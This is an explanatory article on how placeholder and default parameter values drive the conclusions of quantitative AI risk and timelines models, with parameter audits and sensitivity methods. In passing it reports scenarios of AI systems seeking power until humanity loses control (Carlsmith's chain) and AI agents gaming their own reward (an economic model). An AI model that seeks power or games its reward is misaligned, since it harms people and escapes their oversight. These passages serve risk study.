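# How placeholder numbers and unelicited defaults drive the conclusions of quantitative AI risk models

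## What placeholders and defaults are, and how they reach the headline

Quantitative AI risk models turn assumptions about artificial intelligence into a date, a probability or an amount of damage. Some forecast when AI will outperform people at most paid work. Others estimate the chance that it causes a catastrophe, or how much it adds to the yearly cost of cybercrime. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Regulators have begun to ask for risk modeling. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced AI models to assess systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*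 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define this phrase and that the field has no consensus on it.

Each quantitative AI risk model has a headline output, the date, probability or growth figure that people quote. Its parameters are the numbers it needs as input, whether or not readers can see them. A small model may have six parameters and a large one several hundred. Some come from measurement and some from experts, but others have no particular source, and the arithmetic is the same for all of them.

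### Four kinds of model

A chained-probability model breaks an event into steps that must all happen, multiplies their probabilities, and outputs the event's probability. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and outputs the date at which the curve crosses a chosen threshold. A compute model compares the growth of computing power with an estimate of how much a capability requires, and outputs a range of dates with a probability for each. A Bayesian network links causes to effects in a diagram, outputs the probability of any event in it, and updates that probability as evidence comes in.

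Trend extrapolation usually uses the time horizon. This is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it will reach a threshold H in d × log₂(H/h) months. A threshold 32 times the current horizon is five doublings away, or 30 months if each doubling takes six months and 20 months if each takes four. The AI 2027 timelines model, a 2025 forecast, works partly this way.

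Compute models mostly count effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The amount that advanced AI would require is harder to estimate than the amount available. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model the most influential compute model. It bases the requirement on estimates of the brain's computing capacity.

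Bayesian networks require many numbers because each event needs a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for every combination of its causes. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 entries, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues list the work of filling these tables, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated values from experts, among the method's main limits. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides a working example, with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss from the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

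### A chain with its numbers in view

The chain is the easiest of the four to inspect. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lays one out in full. It estimates the probability that what it calls APS systems will cause an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. APS systems are AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and have strategic awareness, meaning a fairly accurate picture of what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the chain assumes that all the earlier steps have come true.

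The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, about the same six steps. Carlsmith's follow-up, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports their answers as of May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
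| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
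| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Total as stated | about 5% | 1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in a note that gives no new values for the individual steps. In the original report, totals ranged from about 1% with low-end inputs to about 40% with high-end inputs, and Carlsmith admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The superforecasters' stated total is five times the product of their medians for the steps. This is possible because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians, but a reader who multiplies the medians will get a different headline figure from one who quotes the stated total.

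### Guesses, placeholders and defaults

A placeholder is a value that a modeller enters to make the model run and intends to replace later, but often never does. If the value is still there in the run that produces the headline output, it has become an unelicited default, meaning a value in that run that nobody measured, fitted to data or gave as a considered judgment. Unelicited defaults can also start as settings that came with the software. The word "default" is not a criticism in American chemical regulation, where an agency writes default assumptions into its guidelines in advance for cases where data are missing, so that outsiders can dispute them. It is a criticism here because unelicited defaults have no such record.

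An inherited parameter is a value that a modeller copies from an earlier model without making a fresh estimate. It may be excellent if the original was, but it can also become outdated. For example, anyone who copies Carlsmith's six numbers into a new model today gets a total of 5%, which Carlsmith himself abandoned in 2022. A convenience prior is a probability distribution that a modeller chose because it is standard or easy to compute with, not because evidence supports its shape.

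The usual remedy for a missing value is elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people who know the subject. Murray and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine risk models, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. To produce estimates at scale, the team also used language models as simulated experts. Their probabilities closely tracked those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, and the gap in total risk widened as the benchmark tasks grew harder. These simulated estimates are hard to classify. A procedure produced them and a human expert reviewed them for implausible entries, so they are not placeholders, but they are not human judgments either. A risk model's provenance, the record of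 where each parameter value came from, has to distinguish them from both.

To combine many uncertain inputs into one result, Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. The spread of the results then reflects the spread of the inputs. A median-parameter run, which runs the model once with every parameter at its median, is quicker but can give a different answer from the simulation's median. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a default entered as a single fixed number has no spread, so it adds nothing to the reported uncertainty. The final range can therefore look narrower than it should when the input people know least about is fixed in this way.

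An honest guess is still legitimate, because it is someone's considered judgment and a placeholder is not. The sixth step in Carlsmith is a borderline case. He gives it 95% and adds, "I haven't thought about this one very much." The guess is thin, but it is his own view and he gives a reason for it, which is that permanent and unintended loss of human power would very likely ruin the value of the future. The superforecasters disagreed and gave the step 40%. If he had entered 95% only to complete the multiplication, the product would have been the same, but they would have had no view to disagree with. A reader can distinguish a guess from a placeholder by asking whether a named person would defend the number, and on what grounds.

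Illustrative values are another category, and they cause trouble only if someone quotes them as estimates. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of AI agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to gaming their own reward. A worked example in the paper uses chosen values, including a shared disaster that leaves people half their income. In that example, expanding AI capacity in one of two sectors raises human welfare, a finding that held in 25 of 27 variations of the reward settings. The paper also gives figures for a charge on AI capacity, but it presents them as illustrations and says that real tax rates would need careful calibration.

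### When a default drives the conclusion

Most models contain some unsupported numbers, and many of them are harmless. A default drives a conclusion when the output is sensitive to its value and nothing supports that value. A sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the output changes when inputs change, can establish whether the output is sensitive to the value, but finding out whether the value is supported requires tracing where it came from.

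The practice of rating a parameter by both its influence on the result and the strength of the knowledge behind it comes from environmental science. In *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues plot each parameter on these two measures. Experts score strength from 0 to 4 on several criteria. On the criterion for evidence, a large sample of direct measurements scores 4, an educated guess 1 and crude speculation 0. Parameters with high influence and low strength fall into what the paper calls the "danger zone".

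One of their cases was a 14-parameter calculation of solvent emissions from paint in the Netherlands. With strength scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, sales statistics scored 0.7 or 0.8, while the assumed solvent content of imported paint and most of the guesses about how much thinner painters add scored 0.3. Yet the imported paint assumption was identified as the most problematic input, and only one of the five thinner guesses, the one for industry, was listed as an important uncertainty. The other four were about as weak, but they hardly affected the total.

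PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, notes that the method's scoring is partly subjective and that the choice of scorers can introduce bias. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also warn that a weakly understood parameter may show low sensitivity, and so look unimportant, only because the model represents it badly.

An invented example shows how much a placeholder can affect the result. Suppose a team wants to estimate the chance that a stolen AI model leads to a major cyberattack. After months of research, it estimates a probability of 0.8 that the thieves can run the model, 0.5 that they find a worthwhile target, and 0.5 that they break in. Someone then enters 0.5 for the last step, in which the defenders fail to contain the breach, to get the spreadsheet working.

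0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02

If the defenders, when asked, would have said 0.1, the headline falls from 10% to 2%, a fivefold change from the one number nobody examined. Raising all three researched values by a tenth of their size would increase the headline only to about 13%. Correcting a factor of 0.95 can raise a product by about 5% at most but can lower it all the way to zero, so any large error in an unexamined value close to 1 must be an overestimate.

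### Five routes into the headline

Unsupported values reach the headline output through constants fixed in code, values copied from earlier models, empty table cells, standard distributions, and website presets.

A default is hardest for a reader to find when it is a constant in the code. The write-up may list twenty inputs with ranges, while a twenty-first, such as the rate at which growth speeds up, is set to a fixed number inside a function. The simulation varies the twenty listed inputs and keeps that one fixed.

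Copied values, by contrast, are usually stated openly and cited. The citation leads to an earlier model, which may cite a still earlier one, and the original source may be a rough guess. Three papers that use the same number then look like three separate pieces of evidence for it, even though they all rely on the same source.

When a modeller leaves a probability blank, the software may still calculate as if a number were there. Some Bayesian-network software starts each new table with equal probabilities, which for a yes-or-no event means 0.5. This default is not neutral in a chain of events, because the headline then depends on how many steps the modeller divided the problem into. Six steps at 0.5 give 1.6%, and ten give 0.1%. Excel treats blanks inconsistently. Multiplying by a blank cell with the asterisk gives zero, while the PRODUCT function skips the blank, which has the same effect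 as a probability of 1.

Standard distributions enter models even when elicitation has gone well. Experts typically give a central value and an interval, as they did for Murray and colleagues, and the modeller then picks a family of curves to fit. If an expert gives a median of 10 attacks a year and a 90% interval from 1 to 100, a lognormal curve through those points leaves about one chance in 2,000 of more than 1,000 attacks. A log-uniform curve, which spreads probability evenly across orders of magnitude, fits the same points and leaves no chance at all. The expert gave no view on how likely more than 1,000 attacks would be, though this far tail may matter most in a model of catastrophes.

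Website presets matter because many readers first see a model as an interactive page and quote the first figure it shows. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how much that figure can depend on the inputs. The Direct Approach is a compute model from the research group Epoch AI, and the XPT was a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast existential risks. With Epoch's default inputs, the model's median arrival year for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) was 2036. It was 2065 with the superforecasters' values for algorithmic progress and spending, and 2052 with the experts' values.

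That comparison shows only that the result is sensitive to the inputs, because Epoch's presets were not placeholders and the elicited values were not clearly better. The superforecasters' figure for spending in 2024 was $35 million, well below the $60 million Epoch had estimated for 2023. For GATE, a later and larger model of AI's economic effects, Epoch warns users that the quantitative predictions are much less reliable than the broad patterns, and suggests that users who get a surprising result change the settings slightly to see whether it holds.

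## Listing every number in a model and where it came from

An audit for unsupported numbers begins with a table that has one row for every number the model uses. The parameter list in a write-up can serve as a first draft, but it is rarely complete, because authors list the inputs they thought about, which leaves out most unelicited defaults.

### The procedure

1. Read the code as well as the write-up, including any settings files. Jurkovic and Lifland, in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, for example, have users type the parameters into a separate file before each run.
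2. List every constant, time series, cap and threshold. Include the threshold in the headline itself, and split a time series into several rows if its parts have different origins.
3. For each row, record the value, the range, the provenance class, who set the value and when.
4. Mark every value that has no range.
5. Check that each published fit feeds the simulation. Change the data behind the fit, run everything again and see whether the headline output moves. If it stays exactly where it was, the number is probably coming from somewhere else.

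Code and write-up can disagree even when the modellers are careful. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that AI will speed up AI research before then. In December 2025, eight months after publication, they added a note about a bug in the code for this speed-up. If the speed-up is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the intended method gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. The error made the model's median date about nine months too early, and nobody could have found it from the write-up alone.

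The provenance class in step 3 depends on what the auditor can find behind a value.

| Class | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|
| Measured | A published measurement of this quantity |
| Fitted | The data, the curve, and a result that matches the value in the code |
| Elicited | The question, the number of experts and their answers |
| Inherited | The earlier model, and the class the value had there |
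| Guessed | A named person who would defend the value, and a reason |
| Placeholder | None of these |

The inventory should also record an inherited value's original class. If two classes seem to fit, the weaker one is safer. Values the model calculates from other rows need no class of their own, but the inventory should name those rows.

### An inventory of Kwa's model

Thomas Kwa's timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate nearly all of AI research and development, is small enough to list in full. Kwa published it in February 2026 through METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa built it as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 timelines model. By Kwa's count, it has 8 parameters and the AI Futures Model has 33.

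Two equations do the work. The first gives the speed at which AI software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms and S′ is its rate of change. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so when f is 0.8 the same staff can put five times as much labour into each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power, respectively, speed up progress. With α at 0.2, five times the labour makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once S has grown tenfold, keeping the same percentage growth takes twice the research output if β is 0.3, and ten times as much if β is 1.

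The second equation converts capability into automation:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises towards 1 without ever reaching it. The parameter v sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Kwa gives a range for its inverse, 1/v, so higher values mean slower automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is about 4.5 times as much at the low end of Kwa's range and 67 times at the high end. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much at the low end and about 240 million times at the high end.

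| Input | Value or range | Provenance class |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5x a year, no range | Guessed or inherited |
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 | Guessed |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Guessed |
| α / (α + ζ), labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 | Guessed or inherited |
| α + ζ, combined returns | 0.8 to 1 | Guessed or inherited |
| β, growing difficulty | 0.3 to 1 | Guessed or inherited |
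| L, human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year; no range | Guessed or inherited |
| C until 2029 | 2.6x a year, no range | Guessed, and consistent with Epoch AI's estimates |
| C from 2030 | 2x a year, slowing to 1.25x by 2058; no range | Inherited from the AI Futures Model, approximately |

The table has nine rows for eight parameters because the two halves of the compute series have different origins. Several classes are vague because the write-up describes all the values together as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", so a reader cannot tell which exponents came from a model and which from a conversation. Kwa says the work took about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact dates, not having thought much about the exact parameter values. These values are guesses rather than placeholders by the test in the previous section,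 since a named person offers them as a view.

The simulation draws each parameter independently from a triangular distribution, whose probability rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly to zero. In the median result, AI automates more than 99% of AI research and development in late 2032. Elsewhere, the same write-up gives the median as mid-2032. This inconsistency is a good reason to give the headline output its own row in the inventory.

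β and 1/v affect that date most, and high values of either delay it. The other parameters have modest effects. Labour's share matters little because automation makes labour grow quickly and computing power also grows quickly, so progress speeds up regardless of which counts for more. METR reports that even a β of 0.9 gives a date in 2034, and that 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to push the date into 2036. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would need high values of both.

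Drawing the two parameters independently makes that combination rare. If each has a one-in-five chance of being high enough, both are high enough 4% of the time when they are independent, but 20% of the time when they always rise and fall together. Kwa offers no evidence for independence, so the thin late tail of the forecast depends partly on an assumption that is missing from the parameter list.

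Three inputs have no range: the starting growth of S, the labour series and the compute series. The first is surprising, since Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind AI timelines. A single run of the two equations, with every range at its midpoint and computing power doubling in 2029, gives 99% automation in early 2033, close to the reported median. Starting S at 3x a year instead of 5x delays the date by only about five months, because slower progress at first leaves more easy improvements for later. But if computing power grows by 1.5x a year from 2029 onwards, the delay is almost two years. A missing range is therefore a reason to test a value, though the test may well show that the value has little effect on the result.

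The write-up also leaves some numbers missing or unclear. It gives the two ends of a triangular distribution but not the peak, which is also needed to define it. It gives a growth rate for computing power of 2.6x until 2029 and 2x from 2030, but no clear rate for 2029 itself. An auditor would look for both values in the simulation notebook, which Kwa links to.

The count of eight leaves out some numbers that the equations fix. In Kwa's model, automation can approach 100% but never reach it, whereas the AI Futures Model uses a curve that levels off at 105% by default, a figure Kwa calls "somewhat arbitrary". Kwa's model also allows no substitution between research tasks, so plentiful AI work on one task cannot make up for scarce human work on another, while the AI Futures Model allows a little. Finally, Kwa combines labour and computing power with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which a 1% increase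 in either input always raises output by a fixed percentage. The matching setting in the AI Futures Model is adjustable, with a median slightly away from the Cobb-Douglas value. Kwa explains each of these choices, and says that the first two are conservative and the third favours earlier dates. They still belong in the inventory, because a parameter fixed inside an equation can affect the result as much as one in a settings file.

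### A published curve that the simulation did not use

The last step of the procedure would have caught a problem in the AI 2027 timelines model. The more detailed of its two methods starts with an estimate of when AI will "saturate" RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Saturation means a score of 1.5, which Lifland and Jurkovic estimate is about what the best human could average. The best AI score at the time was roughly 0.6.

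To get a date, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time. They could not tell from the data where the curve would level off, so they assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with some uncertainty. The curve then reached 1.5 during 2026. They noted that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that every ceiling they tried was well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the model would never have predicted saturation.

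The ceiling did not affect the headline result, because the simulation did not use the fitted curve. titotal read the code and found that none of its functions used the RE-Bench data. The saturation date came from a setting called t_sat_ci, an 80% interval that each forecaster chose. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The fitted curve gave an interval of early 2026 to early 2027, which reflected only the uncertainty about the ceiling.

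titotal at first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up, on the grounds that the authors had left the forecasters' dates out of their summary of parameters. A later correction withdrew the word and apologised for it, because the dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal still holds that the write-up gave readers the impression that the curve fed the simulation. Both points seem right. A reader could find the forecasters' intervals a few lines below the curve, but only someone who opened the code could be sure which of them the simulation used.

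Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" the final estimates, and has defended intuitive adjustments on top of quantitative modelling as a sound way to set parameters. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. This is a reasonable defence of the method, because a forecaster who knows something that the curve leaves out should use it. In the write-up's example, the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record score, so the curve was probably a little too fast.

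But that reason supports later dates. It fits Lifland's interval, which extends four years beyond the curve's. It does not fit Jurkovic's, which according to titotal peaks in mid to late 2025, before the curve's interval begins, so the missing record scores do not explain why Jurkovic's estimate is earlier. An inventory would class both intervals as guessed and list the date from the curve, the date in the simulation and the reason for the difference side by side. The authors have also accepted that the model could plausibly do without the RE-Bench stage, which is partly left over from a version they built before METR published its time-horizon data.

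### Scoring how well a number is supported

Two values in the same provenance class can differ greatly in quality. NUSAP, a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in 1990, includes a way to grade that quality. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The numeral and unit are the value as people normally write it, and the spread is its range or statistical error. The assessment is a short judgment of reliability, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". The pedigree is a set of scores for the process that produced the number.

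The 0-to-4 evidence scale in the previous section is one part of a pedigree. The version PBL describes for emissions data has three more criteria on the same scale: proxy (how closely the thing measured matches the thing wanted), method (how well established the procedure is) and validation (how far anyone has checked the result against independent data). A parameter's strength is the sum of its scores divided by the maximum possible, which is 16 for four criteria.

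In this notation, 1/v, one of the two most influential parameters in Kwa's model, could be recorded as follows. The numeral is a range, 1.5 to 4.2, because Kwa gives no single value. The unit is the increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute for each one-unit increase in the log-odds of automation. The spread is the triangular distribution over that range. For the assessment, an auditor could write "possibly optimistic about speed", because Kwa notes that another researcher, David Rein, would start the range at 2.1 instead of 1.5. The pedigree scores below are illustrative and include the growth of computing power until 2029 for comparison.

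| Criterion | 1/v | Growth of C until 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2 | 3 |
| Evidence | 1 | 2 |
| Method | 1 | 2 |
| Validation | 0 | 1 |
| Strength | 4/16 = 0.25 | 8/16 = 0.5 |

1/v gets the evidence score that the scale sets for educated guesses. It gets a 2 for proxy because effective compute is a fair stand-in for the ability to automate research, but not the same thing. Asking around is a preliminary method of unknown reliability. Validation gets a 0 because nobody has tested the value against the past. Kwa doubts such a test is feasible, since AI automated very little research before 2025. Computing power scores higher because it is closer to something people can count and Epoch AI's estimates provide a partial check.

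Another scorer could easily put any of these scores one point higher or lower, which is why van der Sluijs and colleagues had 19 experts score the inputs of a global energy model. The team limited the scoring to 39 of the model's roughly 300 variables, choosing those that either had a large effect in a sensitivity analysis or worried one of the modellers. The experts discussed each group of parameters together but scored them individually. The team did not ask for a consensus, because it regarded disagreement as part of the uncertainty. The experts also judged how far each value depended on the optimism, preferences or politics of whoever estimated it. The same check would suit AI timelines, because many modellers have public views about the date.

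The average can hide a serious gap. In the Dutch paint study from the previous section, the sales figures for ship paint scored 3, 3.5 and 4 on the first three criteria and 0 for validation, yet their overall strength was still 0.7. An inventory should therefore show the separate scores next to the overall strength.

Separate scores also help in choosing what to do next. For 1/v, Kwa proposes repeated studies of uplift, meaning how much more work researchers get done with AI than without it. Other suggestions are to compare older models with newer ones or to count the tasks AI takes over each year. Even a few direct measurements would raise the evidence score for 1/v from 1 to 3, and 1/v is one of the two parameters that move the date most.

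## Testing which numbers move the result

The next step after the inventory is a sensitivity analysis, to find which numbers move the headline output. This differs from an uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the output is. A Monte Carlo simulation that gives a range of dates is an uncertainty analysis. To make it a sensitivity analysis, the modeller has to work out how much of the range comes from each input. Modellers often confuse the two. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers, 24 of which contained only an uncertainty analysis.

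The table lists five kinds of test, from the quickest to the most thorough. The run counts are for a model with 33 inputs, the same number as the AI Futures Model.

| Test | Runs needed | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one input at a time | 67 | The effect of each input near the central values |
| Extreme values | 2 for each doubtful number | Whether a number could change the conclusion at all |
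| Switching a component off | 1 for each component | The effect of an assumption inside the equations |
| Screening | About 340 | Which inputs have almost no effect |
| Variance-based indices | About 35,000 | Each input's share of the uncertainty |

The last two figures assume ten random paths and 1,000 random samples, respectively. If one run takes a second, the most thorough test takes about ten hours, so computing time is rarely a good reason to skip that test for a model of this size.

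### The cheaper tests

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the tests differ. Let G be the gap between today's effective compute and the amount a capability requires, counted in factors of ten. Let g be the number of factors of ten by which effective compute grows each year. The time until the capability arrives is

T = G / g

With G = 5 and g = 0.5, T is 10 years.

To test one input at a time, the modeller keeps the others at their central values, moves that input up and down, and records the output. Each input should move across its own range, because equal percentage changes measure only how the formula responds, not how uncertain each input is. For example, raising G by 10% gives 11 years and raising g by 10% gives 9.1 years, so the two inputs look about equally important. But if the 90% intervals are 3.6 to 6.9 for G and 0.22 to 1.14 for g, moving G across its interval gives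 7 to 14 years, while moving g across its interval gives 4 to 23.

An extreme-value test suits placeholders because it doesn't need such a range. In the stolen-model example from the first section, the three researched steps multiply to 0.2, and the last step is a placeholder of 0.5. Replacing the placeholder with 0 and then with 1 gives headlines of 0% and 20%. The placeholder therefore cannot affect the decision of a reader who would act only on a risk above 25%. If the reader would act at 5%, the decision depends on whether the last step reaches 0.25, since that brings the headline to 5%. The team can then ask the defenders whether their chance of failing to contain a breach is above or below 0.25, which is easier to answer than a request for an exact probability.

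Testing extreme values also exposes coding errors. When g is close to zero, T should be enormous. If the date barely moves, something else in the code is setting it.

Some assumptions are built into the equations and have no number to vary. The modeller can test these by switching a component off or replacing it with a simpler one. The AI Futures Model's website has checkboxes that do this for some of its features. Kwa's model drops several components at once, and METR's write-up concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This gives some reassurance about the components Kwa removed, but less about the inputs the two models share, such as the growth of computing power after 2030.

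A model's input measurements can also depend on analysis choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that pulls a fitted curve towards moderate values. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. If the trend is extrapolated with a four-month doubling time, starting from a 20% lower horizon delays the date a given horizon is reached by only about five and a half weeks. But the correction also makes the trend less steep, because it lowers the latest points most, and over several years the slower growth can delay that date more than the lower starting point does.

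### Screening a model with many inputs

When a model has hundreds of inputs or runs slowly, screening can identify the inputs that hardly matter. The most common method, which Max Morris published in 1991, starts from a random combination of input values. The modeller changes one input by a set step, records the change in output, then changes a second input without resetting the first, and continues until every input has changed once. Repeating this from other random starting points gives several estimates of each input's effect.

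The average size of these effects, ignoring their signs, ranks the inputs. Keeping the signs would let the effects cancel out for an input that raises the output in some places and lowers it in others. A large spread in an input's effects means that they depend on its own starting value or on the other inputs.

Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty management in complex models*, applied this method to the global energy model from the previous section, varying its inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 times their default values. About a third of the inputs noticeably affected projected carbon dioxide emissions, and for many of these the effect depended on the values of other inputs. A third is a large share, since only a few inputs usually have much influence on any one output, according to a rule of thumb described by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) in *The future of sensitivity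 analysis*. They also warn that the results of such methods can depend heavily on the size of the step, which modellers tend to overlook.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based indices, or Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the output's variance comes from each input. For an output Y and an input X_i, the first-order index is

S_i = Var( E[Y | X_i] ) / Var(Y)

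E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is fixed and the other inputs vary. The index is the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if someone learned the true value of X_i.

The total index is

ST_i = E[ Var(Y | X_~i) ] / Var(Y)

X_~i stands for every input except X_i. The index ST_i is the fraction of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if we knew the true values of X_~i. It includes X_i's own effect and its interactions with other inputs, which are effects that arise only when the inputs change together. With three inputs, ST_1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123, where S_12 is the share of variance from the interaction between inputs 1 and 2.

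Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?*, match each index to a decision. A team that can research only one input should choose the one with the highest first-order index. To simplify its model, a team can fix any input whose total index is close to zero. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify fixing an input, because an input with no effect by itself can have a large effect in combination with others.

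The modeller can estimate both indices from pairs of runs. For the total index, the two runs use the same inputs except for a fresh random draw of X_i. The modeller takes half the squared difference between the outputs, averages it over many pairs, and divides by the variance of Y. For the first-order index, the two runs share only X_i, and the index is one minus the ratio calculated in the same way.

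These calculations normally assume that the inputs are independent, and they measure importance by variance, which is an odd choice for an output with a long tail. Puy and colleagues discuss an example that other researchers designed to discredit the method, in which one random input is divided by another. Both inputs have a total index of 0.5462, although the numerator has a longer tail and looks more important on a graph. Puy and colleagues correctly reply that the two are equally important by the method's definition, but a reader worried about catastrophe may care more about the tail than the variance. One alternative in Razavi and colleagues' review is to sort the simulation runs by whether the output crosses a threshold, such as arrival before 2030, and compare the inputs in the two groups.

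### A default with no range

For T = G/g, taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln T = ln G − ln g

Suppose that ln G has a standard deviation of 0.2 and ln g one of 0.5, and that the two are independent. These figures correspond to the 90% intervals above. The variances add:

Var(ln T) = 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29

The growth rate g accounts for 0.25/0.29, or 86%, of the variance, and the gap G for the other 14%. The first-order and total indices are the same here because subtraction creates no interaction between the inputs. If G and g are lognormal and the output is T in years, the first-order indices are 84% for g and 12% for G, and the remaining 3% or so comes from their interaction.

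Now suppose that nobody researched g, and the modeller fixed it in the code at 0.5. In the same analysis, the variance of ln T falls to 0.04 and G accounts for all of it, although g is just as uncertain as before. A team that followed this result would spend its research budget on the gap rather than the growth rate.

Fixing g also narrows the headline range. The 90% interval for T is about 4 to 24 years when both inputs are uncertain, but about 7 to 14 years when g is fixed, and the chance of arrival within five years drops from 10% to about 1 in 4,000. Readers can't tell this from the output, because a sensitivity analysis gives no information about a number that has no range, and more runs or a better method will not change that. Before running any test, the modeller has to go through the inventory and give every fixed value a range, or at least test it at its extremes.

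### Ranges that stop short of the threshold

The test can miss an important number if the range given to it is too narrow. T falls to five years when g reaches 1, which has about a one-in-twelve chance of happening under the wider distribution above. If the modeller instead gives g a range of 0.4 to 0.6, T stays between 8 and 13 years, and a planner who needs to know whether the capability could arrive within five years would wrongly conclude that g doesn't affect the answer.

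The safety model for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 286 sub-models and assumed that the rock had low permeability, so water would take a long time to reach the waste. Later evidence could raise the permeability figure by a factor of 10,000. Varying the original figure within a modest range could not have shown the effect of such a large change.

An input's range may be narrow because the modeller wanted a more certain result. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's warning that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs when the honest output is too wide to be useful. A reviewer can guard against this without relying on the modeller's range, by finding the input value at which the conclusion changes and asking whether anyone can rule that value out.

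### Effects that appear only in combination

Suppose a model has two routes to the same capability, each expected to take 10 years, and outputs the shorter time. Delaying one route to 20 years leaves the answer at 10, because the other route still takes 10. Delaying both gives 20. Someone who tested the delays one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Kwa's model has a milder version of this problem, since its date moves past 2036 only when two parameters are both high.

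*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how few of the possible combinations of inputs are explored by tests that change one input at a time. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube, with the central values in the middle. Moving one input at a time can reach the centre of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme together. Every tested point lies within a ball that touches the faces and fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube.

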